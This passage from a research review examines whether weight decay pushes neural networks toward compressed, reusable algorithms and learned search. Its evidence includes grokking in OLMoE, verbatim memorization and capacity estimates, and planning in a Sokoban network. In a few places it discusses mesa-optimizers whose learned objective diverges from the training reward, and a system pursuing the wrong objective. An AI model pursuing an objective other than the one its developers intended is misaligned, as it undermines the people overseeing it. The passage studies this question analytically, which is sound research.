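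Lv and colleagues tested only one weight decay value, λ = 0.1, and the model's final copying accuracy was higher than in a plain run. Dropout also raised final accuracy and moved the jump in accuracy forward to 10 billion tokens, but they report no such shift for weight decay. Copying appeared after about 38,000 steps at three different batch sizes, even though the models had seen different amounts of text by then. It appeared earlier with a higher learning rate, so the benefit of weight decay may have come from a higher effective learning rate.

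### Benchmark gains after the loss levels off

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 benchmark questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They counted a text as memorized once its average loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value.

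Li and colleagues found no global grokking, in which a model first memorizes most of its data and later generalizes on most tasks. Different texts met the criterion for memorization at different times. The researchers therefore grouped the texts by when they met it, grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and paired each group of texts with a group of questions on similar content. In the four pairs they plotted for mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the related texts had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts whose loss leveled off later.

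"Memorized" is a misleading word for these texts. The loss threshold in the chemistry tests was between 1.5 and 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% to 22% for the correct token. A model with that loss can't recite a passage. Li and colleagues note that the loss on a text may level off before the model has trained on it, in which case the model must be using what it learned from other texts.

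The sudden gains come partly from how the questions are grouped. Grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model starts answering them consistently makes each group's average accuracy jump at that checkpoint, even if overall accuracy rises smoothly. The grouping doesn't guarantee a delay, but focusing on texts that leveled off early makes one more likely. Pairing the groups at random would show how much of the delay comes from this selection.

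New training data could also explain the gains. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, so it saw about 500 billion between one checkpoint and the next. At the proportions given in the paper, about 1.6 billion of these came from mathematical web pages. The model could have learned more mathematics from those pages while its loss on easier texts had little room left to fall.

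A falling learning rate is a less complete explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues lowered the rate to zero over the last 100 billion tokens, and that decay can explain only gains at the end. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) notes that the rate was not constant before then. A plateau in the loss may also partly reflect noise from a high learning rate. In experiments for *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), models trained at different learning rates reached equivalent training losses once the rate had fallen to zero.

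The most interesting evidence for compression comes from the experts that OLMoE selects in each layer. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, texts within the group came to use more similar sequences of experts. Pairs of a mathematics text and a code text showed no steady trend. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model finding shared structure that encodes its data more efficiently. The similarity correlated closely with benchmark accuracy, but the correlation was based on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. All the checkpoints came from a single run with λ = 0.1, so the study can't show whether weight decay caused the change.

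### Delayed learning of grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them every 100 steps without fine-tuning. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered, ungrammatical one, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

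Each item contains a short phrase with the altered word and the context needed to judge it. If either version of this phrase appeared word for word in the training text, the item counted as exposed. The table shows how many more steps the unexposed items took than the exposed ones to reach 80% accuracy in three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect example | Lag in steps |
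|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 |
| Subject and verb, with the verb altered | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, with the noun altered | the students perform / the student perform | 300–900 (two runs) |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went bad / the mushroom gone bad | 500–600 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 400–500 |

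Random splits of the items into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags this long. A sixth set of items, also on determiners and nouns, had no lag, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Five of the six sets that met their other criteria therefore had a lag.

The choice of threshold affects the length of the lag but doesn't create the improvement. In one run, the unexposed determiner items reached 70% accuracy at step 500, 80% at step 1,000 and 90% at step 1,400. The average difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect sentences also rose, from −1.87 at step 100 to 0.23 at step 500 and 3.12 at step 2,000. Additional data and changes in the learning rate are less of a problem than in the OLMoE study, because both groups of items come from the same checkpoints.

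Word frequency is a stronger rival explanation. Phrases that appear word for word in a sample of web text probably contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner anyway. Random splits don't control for this. An item counted as exposed even if its phrase appeared only late in training, possibly after the model had begun to pass the item. The models also had not fitted their training text before they generalized, since the training loss was still falling steeply, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000.

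On most of the phenomena, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on unexposed items sooner than the 130-million-parameter one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity and so has to find general patterns earlier. But the larger model also trained at half the learning rate, which could explain the difference by itself.

The evidence for compression inside these models is mixed. The number of bits needed to encode the grammatical test phrases fell mostly during the lag, but this measures how well the model predicts the phrases and doesn't count the bits needed to describe the model itself. The differences between the model's representations of correct and incorrect sentences spread over more directions after generalization. One might have expected fewer directions if the model had been simplifying its representation of grammar.

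### Delays without a competing circuit

Muckatira and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so the lags in grammar are no better evidence for norm pressure than the delays in OLMoE. A skill can appear late because its circuit forms slowly, even when there is no memorizing circuit for weight decay to remove. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The direct contribution of heads that favor copying peaked after 9 billion tokens, while another set of heads had little influence until 336 billion tokens and a strong influence only after 2.5 trillion.

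A better test would be to start several runs from the same checkpoint, just after the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, and continue them on the same data with different values of λ. If stronger decay shortened the delay even when the effective learning rates matched, pressure on the norm would be a plausible cause. If the delay stayed the same, the benefit of weight decay would more likely come from faster learning.

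## Verbatim memorization in larger models

Language models store some of their training text word for word, and within a family of models the larger ones usually store more. This is weak evidence against a strong pressure to compress. It counts as evidence because a network under that pressure might be expected to use extra parameters for better rules instead of copied text. It is weak mainly because storing a passage that occurs many times is itself a good way to compress the training data.

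### Extractable text

Most studies define memorization much as *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does. A string is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that precede it in the training data and always picking the most likely next token. The strings in that paper were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

A model can pass this test on text it never saw, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the passages, completed 40%.

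Morris and colleagues subtract such guesses directly. Let p_model be the probability that a trained model gives to a passage, and p_ref the probability under a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. The number of bits memorized is

log₂ [max(p_model, p_ref) / p_ref]

If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs only 10, the trained model has memorized 140 bits of it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on text without duplicates, extraction became rarer as the dataset grew, until it succeeded almost as rarely on training passages as on new ones. The extractions that still succeeded came from the models' general ability to predict text.

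Extraction also doesn't reveal where a model learned a passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4 on a copyrighted book, though the model had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned from other sources.

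A model can learn a fact without memorizing a particular text that states it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained some models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply details about the people described.

### Size, repetition and forgetting

Carlini and colleagues studied models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. On a sample with many repeated passages, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share that a model could reproduce verbatim from a prompt by 19 percentage points. Models were more likely to reproduce passages that had more copies in the training data, and longer prompts also made reproduction more likely. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

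Training data can affect memorization more than model size does. OPT's developers trained it on a deduplicated dataset similar to the Pile, GPT-Neo's training set. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Deduplication may explain this, but the two datasets also differed in other ways.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorization during training in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction, a looser test that also counts ordinary good predictions. Larger models needed fewer passes through the same text to get 90% of its tokens right. To measure forgetting, the researchers trained each model once on a batch of new text and then returned to the usual data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and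 then leveled off, remaining higher in larger models.

That higher level is only weak evidence that larger models forget less, because a larger model would rank the correct token first more often even in text it had never seen. The largest model's learning rate was also one-sixth of the smallest model's. Tirumala and colleagues compared memorization speed at equal learning rates, but they describe no such comparison for forgetting. They set weight decay to zero, so all the forgetting came from training on other text.

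Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, dispute that larger models memorize faster but agree that they forget less. They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and calculated how further updates would change the loss on passages that the finished model could recite. For passages with more than five copies in the training data, updates from other text and from weight decay both tended to erase the memory, so the model had to see the passage again to keep it. These updates had much less effect on rarer memorized passages.

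This erosion weakened as models grew, and in the largest models weight decay slightly helped the memorized passages on average. But Eichin and colleagues estimated these effects from saved checkpoints, leaving out Adam's running average of past gradients, and did not train models with different values of λ.

In a controlled experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose which items to insert and how many copies of each to include (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize an item. The same number of copies had less effect when the training text grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. When the insertions appeared only in the first quarter of training, the models had forgotten them by the end.

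Weight decay could explain part of this dilution. All the models used λ = 0.1. Four evenly spaced copies of a passage would be about 12,000 steps apart in the shorter run and 60,000 in the longer one. At the average learning rate, decay alone would leave 77% of an update's direct contribution after 12,000 steps and 27% after 60,000. But a longer interval also gives other text more time to overwrite the passage, and a larger corpus contains more text that competes for the same parameters.

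*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less verbatim memorization in models with 1 billion parameters than in models with 3 billion trained under the same conditions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), 1-billion-parameter models trained with larger batches recited more of the text they had seen over 32 times. Training with larger batches takes fewer steps for the same amount of text, so total weight decay is lower if the learning rate and λ stay the same.

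### Whole books

Extraction rates vary widely between texts, which averages don't show. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating the test about every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In a book published after the models' training, only the copyright notice and popular quotes came close to this threshold.

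Llama 3.1 70B passed the test on about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table gives the share of two books that models would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least 50% probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.26% |
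| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 0.12% |

The two Llama models have nearly the same number of parameters, so the tenfold difference on Harry Potter must come mainly from their data or training. None of the models had memorized much of *Sandman Slim*, and the smallest model had memorized the largest share.

Commercial models also store some books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of two in-copyright books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments, which covered models from four companies, yielded 10% of a book or less.

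### Capacity in bits per parameter

Judging whether models have spare capacity requires an estimate of how much they can store. Morris and colleagues measured this with random strings, which contain no rule to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to specify, so a string takes 704 bits. To calculate how much a model had stored, they subtracted the bits still needed to encode all the strings using the trained model from the original total.

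As the dataset grew, the amount of information stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision of each weight added only 9% to the capacity. The overall estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

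Other methods give lower figures. Fully trained networks in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) stored 2.9 bits per parameter when memorizing random pairings of numbers. Song and Ye estimated 0.785 bits per parameter for their small transformers. Capacity evidently depends on architecture, task and training. Applying any of these figures to a model thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

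Even at the highest of these estimates, 3.6 bits per parameter, large models can store only a small fraction of their training data. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, the scale of Meta's Llama 3 models, that is 0.017 bits per token. If the model's general knowledge of language left 2 bits of uncertainty per token, storing the whole corpus would take 30 trillion bits, about 120 times its capacity. The model has to leave out nearly all the detail in its training text, so parameter scarcity may still push it toward general rules.

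A model can memorize whole books despite this scarcity. At 2 bits per token, a 100,000-token novel takes 200,000 bits, less than a millionth of the estimated capacity.

The capacity figure may nonetheless overstate how full a language model gets. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so even with a dataset of 4 million strings, the model trained on each string about 500 times. On that dataset, a model with about 8 million parameters still stored roughly a fifth less than its maximum, and they expected further training to close the gap. A language model may train on most passages only once, so it might fail to store a passage because one exposure is too few, even if it has room. The corpus arithmetic shows that the model can't store everything, but it doesn't show that lack of room limits the model at any given point in training.

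### Memorization as efficient storage

The argument that compression pressure is weak starts from the extra room a larger model has relative to its data. If the model uses that room to store more passages, then weight decay and other biases must be too weak to favor general circuits. Scale would then favor memorized answers over search, much as Shah suggested.

Storing more text verbatim doesn't imply weaker pressure to compress. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to encode with general knowledge of the language alone, and storing it in the weights also takes 150 bits. If the passage occurs once, storing it saves 150 bits on the data and adds 150 to the model, so the total description length stays the same. If it occurs 100 times, storing it saves 15,000 bits on the data and still adds only 150 to the model, so an ideal compressor would store it.

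A compressor with limited room should store the passages that save the most bits for the space they take. With more room, it can also store passages that occur less often. Larger models would therefore memorize more text, and need fewer copies of each passage in the training data, even if they used every bit efficiently. Carlini and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found this pattern, but it doesn't show whether the models store text efficiently or lack pressure to compress.

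Memorizing passages may also require less weight norm than it would if each passage needed its own circuit. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 160-million-parameter model in which only the feed-forward layers could change. It still learned to recite an average of 40 tokens of a passage that appeared once in every 10,000 examples, about 80% of what it recited when all its weights could change. The attention heads it had already developed for ordinary text were mostly good enough for recall. Eichin and colleagues found that disabling a single attention head could remove the memorized passages they tested in models with up to 1 billion parameters, which suggests that many passages share a mechanism. In grokking, the weight norm needed for memorization rises with every example, but here some of the weights involved are shared among passages and with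 general language skills.

The total amount of memorized text can also grow while the amount per parameter falls. The table combines Carlini and colleagues' results on a random sample of training text with the results for the Pythia models in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Extractable share | Percentage points per billion parameters |
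|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.125 | 4% | 32 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 7% | 1.2 |
| Pythia | 1 | 0.76% | 0.76 |
| Pythia | 2.8 | 1.3% | 0.46 |
| Pythia | 12 | 3.07% | 0.26 |

The first two rows come from prompts of 950 tokens, so only comparisons within a family are meaningful. From GPT-Neo to GPT-J, the number of parameters rose 48-fold, while the extractable share rose less than twofold. In Pythia, extraction rose fourfold as model size rose twelvefold.

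Memorization per parameter probably declines less than exact matching suggests, because exact matching misses more memorized text in larger models. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* finds that larger models have more passages that they reproduce in only some attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that counts of exact copies increasingly understate near-verbatim copying as models grow. A falling rate per parameter wouldn't prove strong pressure to compress, because the models in a family share the same training text, which may run out of passages that are easy to memorize.

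### Measuring the cost of one more passage

Training a model to memorize additional random strings could test whether it has spare capacity or already uses its capacity efficiently. With spare capacity, it can store the strings without getting worse at anything else. Otherwise, the strings have to displace other memories or raise the loss on ordinary text.

One could test this by adding increasing numbers of random strings to the training data, each repeated often enough for the model to store it. A control run would contain just as much random text but never repeat a string, so the model would lose the same amount of useful training, but storing the strings would do little to reduce its training loss. The difference between the two runs' loss on new, ordinary text would measure how much storing the strings worsens the model's other predictions. Morris and colleagues' formula would give the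 number of bits stored.

Wei and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their models performed no worse on general benchmarks after training with the inserted text. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models with only the book passages and paraphrases, only the private information or only the test questions, and each model memorized its items about as well as the model that received everything. The insertions were too small to tell whether these results reflect spare capacity. Their reported proportions imply roughly 45,000 distinct items totaling about 4 million tokens. At 3 bits per token, storing them would take 13 million bits, less than half a percent of the model's estimated capacity.

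Memorization can displace general rules in small networks. In the transformers described earlier, for example, memorizing random subtraction answers hindered the addition rule. It is still an open question whether storing text has a similar effect in large language models.

None of these studies of model size varied weight decay. Tirumala and colleagues set it to zero, Wei and colleagues kept it at 0.1, and Carlini and Cooper and their colleagues tested models that had already been trained. Han and colleagues did vary it, but they measured the average gap between training and validation loss, which doesn't show which passages a model can reproduce verbatim.

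The missing experiment would vary λ and model size together, with matched effective learning rates, and measure how many copies of a passage a model needs in training before it can reproduce it verbatim. If stronger decay raised that number at every size, weight decay would be making memorization harder even in models with more capacity. If the effect faded as models grew, as the estimates by Eichin and colleagues tentatively suggest, weight decay would be unlikely to keep pushing models to compress at larger scales.

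## Whether low norm favors reusable algorithms and search

Weight decay could lead a model to store less of its training text without leading it to learn search. The 2019 argument for learned search was that a search procedure has a short description. Weight decay favors small weights, so premise 5 depends on a connection between small weights and short descriptions.

### Four meanings of "simple"

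A network can be simple because its weights have a small norm, because they take few bits to specify, because a short program computes the same function, or because the function takes little computation. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees another.

In a comment on evhub's post, John Maxwell pointed out that an L2 penalty makes a network's output smoother without shortening the network's description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the output smoother. A random walk changes gradually, but describing its path means listing every step, whereas a tall square wave jumps up and down but can be described in one sentence. Maxwell thought the case for learned search was about description length, so if training is biased toward smoothness, it would be unclear why it should find search.

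Abudy and colleagues found a large gap between norm and description length when they also let their evolutionary search add and remove neurons, again starting from exact solutions. The table gives the number of bits needed to describe each network.

| Task | Starting network | Selected by description length | Selected with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 600 |
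| Two types of nested brackets | 579 | 327 | 2,248 |
| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | 1,200 |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 1,330 |

The gap was smaller when the search could change only weights and biases. For equal numbers of a's and b's, the L2 penalty then led to 268 bits instead of 600.

Short programs can also need a lot of computation. One very short sorting program shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For ten items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Standard sorting programs are longer but need only a few dozen comparisons.

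### What a small norm measures

A small norm corresponds to different kinds of simplicity depending on whether the network can reuse its weights. In a feedforward network, each layer runs once, so an algorithm that repeats a step 100 times needs 100 copies of that step.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects the size of the weights to the amount of computation in networks with residual connections. The basic measure is

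R = Σ |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖

where θ_i is a weight and the other factor is how strongly the network's output f responds to it. A heuristic argument suggests that one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections while keeping the error near ε. The proof uses a more complicated version of R. It implies that minimizing this version leads to a circuit of logic gates at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the result could have up to a million.

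A circuit of this kind has no loops. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a function's running time is much longer than its description, as it often is for search. The measure also differs from the L2 norm because it sums absolute weights, each scaled by its effect on the output.

Musat proved that small norms correspond more closely to short programs in looped networks. The proof assumes that every weight is a multiple of some fixed precision. Each nonzero weight therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few connections. Describing n connections takes about n log₂ n bits, mostly to specify which units they connect.

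But the theorem concerns the best possible weights, and Musat does not analyze whether training finds them. Near-optimal compression also requires a stronger penalty as the task gets more complex. In ordinary trained networks, a small norm doesn't imply few connections, since many tiny weights can also have a small norm.

A transformer is partly looped, because it applies the same weights to every token. Within one pass, however, it processes the tokens in parallel, so successive steps of an algorithm need separate layers. Wang and colleagues' transformer therefore needed two copies of a fact to use it in either step of a combination. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes input to the next pass, which uses all the weights again. Musat treats this as another form of looping.

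### The dispute over compression and search

Hubinger, writing as evhub, argued that larger models can be simpler. He suspected that their "essential complexity" would be lower if it could be measured separately from the noise in their weights. Because there is a lot of that noise, he didn't mean that the weights take fewer bits to specify. He accepted that larger models can be more complex until they reach zero training error, which language models don't do in a single pass through their text. Shah replied that the case for learned search shouldn't depend on larger models being simpler, because humans are also "underparameterized" and should still count as mesa-optimizers.

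Another objection is that the compression argument ignores how much computation search requires. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory per pass. If search means generating many candidates, scoring them and returning the best, it uses layers and neurons that could have improved the answer directly. Human programmers often choose search because short code saves them time, but that reason doesn't apply to gradient descent. Trained networks might therefore contain large collections of heuristics instead. Search would be more likely in tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

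Defenders of the compression argument reply that good search methods examine few candidates because they use general-purpose heuristics. One is to drop a constraint and use the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which path to try first. Dropping a constraint works for many problems, so a network could learn the method once and reuse it. Search can also break a problem into smaller ones and apply the same procedure to each.

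Some of this disagreement is about the word "search". A procedure that uses good heuristics to consider a dozen options is search in a broad sense, but not in the sense of checking many candidates. The broad sense seems more relevant to safety, because a system could competently pursue the wrong objective either way. Still, the reply only shows that search can take less computation than the objection assumes, not that gradient descent finds general-purpose heuristics before narrow ones.

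### A toy comparison of a table and a search

A simple calculation shows how much weight sharing could matter. Suppose a network has to act correctly in m situations. If storing each action adds c to the squared norm, a table of all the actions adds mc. Now suppose a search takes k sequential steps, and the weights for one step add s. A feedforward network needs k copies of those weights, which add ks, while a network that can reuse its weights needs only one copy.

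The numbers below are invented, with c = 2 and s = 500.

| Situations (m) | Steps (k) | Table | Search with separate copies | Search with one shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 500 |

A ten-step search with a separate copy for each step has a smaller norm than the table only if there are more than 2,500 situations. If the steps share one copy, 250 situations are enough regardless of the number of steps, so weight decay would favor a long search as much as a short one.

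A table is also an unusually weak alternative to search. Suppose 20 heuristics, each adding 50 to the squared norm, handle 95% of 10,000 situations, and a table handles the other 500. The total squared norm is 2,000, which is less than that of a ten-step search with a separate copy for each step but more than that of one with a shared copy. Collections of heuristics could therefore have the smallest norm in feedforward networks even when tables don't.

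The weight norm doesn't reflect two further obstacles to repeating a step across layers. First, a network with 50 layers can't carry out 100 successive steps in one pass if each step takes a full layer, however little norm the steps need. Second, if the layers don't share weights, training has to develop the step separately in each layer, whereas every use of a shared step helps to train the same weights.

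### In-context learning with and without weight decay

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, provides some evidence about reusable algorithms. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with memorization in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their 12-layer transformer saw eight labeled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. The model could copy the label from the input, since three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, or memorize it, since each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. To test for copying, the researchers gave the characters new labels that the model could learn only from the input.

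In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the model first learned to copy labels. Over tens of millions of training steps, this ability faded and stored labels gradually replaced it, even as the training loss kept falling. A moderate L2 penalty prevented the change for as long as training lasted, and the stored labels faded instead. With a stronger penalty, copying faded, as it had without one. Making the network deeper didn't preserve copying either. Singh and colleagues infer that copying requires a smaller norm than storing labels, which is what circuit efficiency would predict for one rule that covers 32,000 images. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the effect of the penalty, and each setting had only two runs.

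Copying lasted longer when weight decay applied only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but it still faded when decay applied only to attention. Earlier work suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a transformer memorizes, so decay there would mainly weaken the stored labels.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, show that weight decay can even remove the general rule. In their small transformer, copying faded when decay was stronger on attention than on the feed-forward layers. They explain this with a simplified loss:

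loss ≈ M e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

Here w is the strength of the copying circuit, and M shrinks as the network memorizes the labels. The loss is lowest when w e^w = M/λ. With λ = 0.001, the best w is about 5.2 when M is 1, but only 0.57 when M is 0.001. Once the network has memorized the labels well enough, little gradient remains to maintain the copying circuit, and decay shrinks it. This resembles the cleanup phase of grokking, except that decay removes the rule rather than the memorized answers.

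Learning speed mattered more than capacity in these experiments. The network memorized the items when there were well under 10,000 and learned to copy when there were well over that number, although its feed-forward layers could apparently store at least 50,000. Memorizing ten times as many items took about five times as long, which gave the network time to learn copying first.

The two strategies can also share weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer transformer in which copying gave way to a hybrid. The network still took the label from its input but used stored knowledge to decide which label was right. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. Changing the data so that the examples included the exact image to be labeled was enough to preserve copying. Circuits that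 share weights don't have separate norms, which makes it harder to say which is more efficient.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar slow fading in another task, where a transformer classified points from examples. Copying a label is a reusable algorithm in all these cases, but it doesn't involve comparing plans or scoring possible outcomes.

### Learned planning in Sokoban

The best evidence that networks can learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined DRC, a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Before each move, DRC runs the same three layers three times.

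*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified plans in the network's activations and showed that changing them changed its behavior. The plans emerged in training together with an ability to benefit from extra computation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism:

1. Certain groups of activations, which they call path channels, mark the direction in which a box will move from each square.
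2. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one or a few squares at a time.
3. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but making its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four other training runs.

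The network also uses extra time to improve its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, and that its plans improve faster while it circles. Giving it six extra steps to compute at the start eliminated about three quarters of this early circling.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its learned objective differs slightly, and harmlessly, from its training reward. Training deducts 0.1 points for each move, but the strength of a planned path doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to favor short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. It searches in the broad sense that it builds and compares alternative paths, but it doesn't check a long list of complete plans.

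These studies explain how the network plans, but not whether regularization helped produce the planning. Other features of the setup could account for it, since the network reuses its weights, the levels vary, and Sokoban offers few reliable shortcuts. A direct test would be to train recurrent and feedforward networks at several strengths of weight decay and look for the same planning mechanism in each.

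### How far premise 5 holds

Premise 5 is more plausible for reusable algorithms than for search. In small networks, weight decay can favor both modular addition and in-context copying over stored answers, although for copying this depends on which layers the decay affects. Training produced search in the Sokoban network, but there is no comparable evidence that a preference for small weights was the reason.

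Within a single pass of a feedforward network, weight decay may even work against search, because every additional step needs more weights. When a model reasons step by step in writing, additional steps need no additional weights. If weight decay favors search in language models at all, it is therefore more likely to do so in written reasoning than within a single pass.
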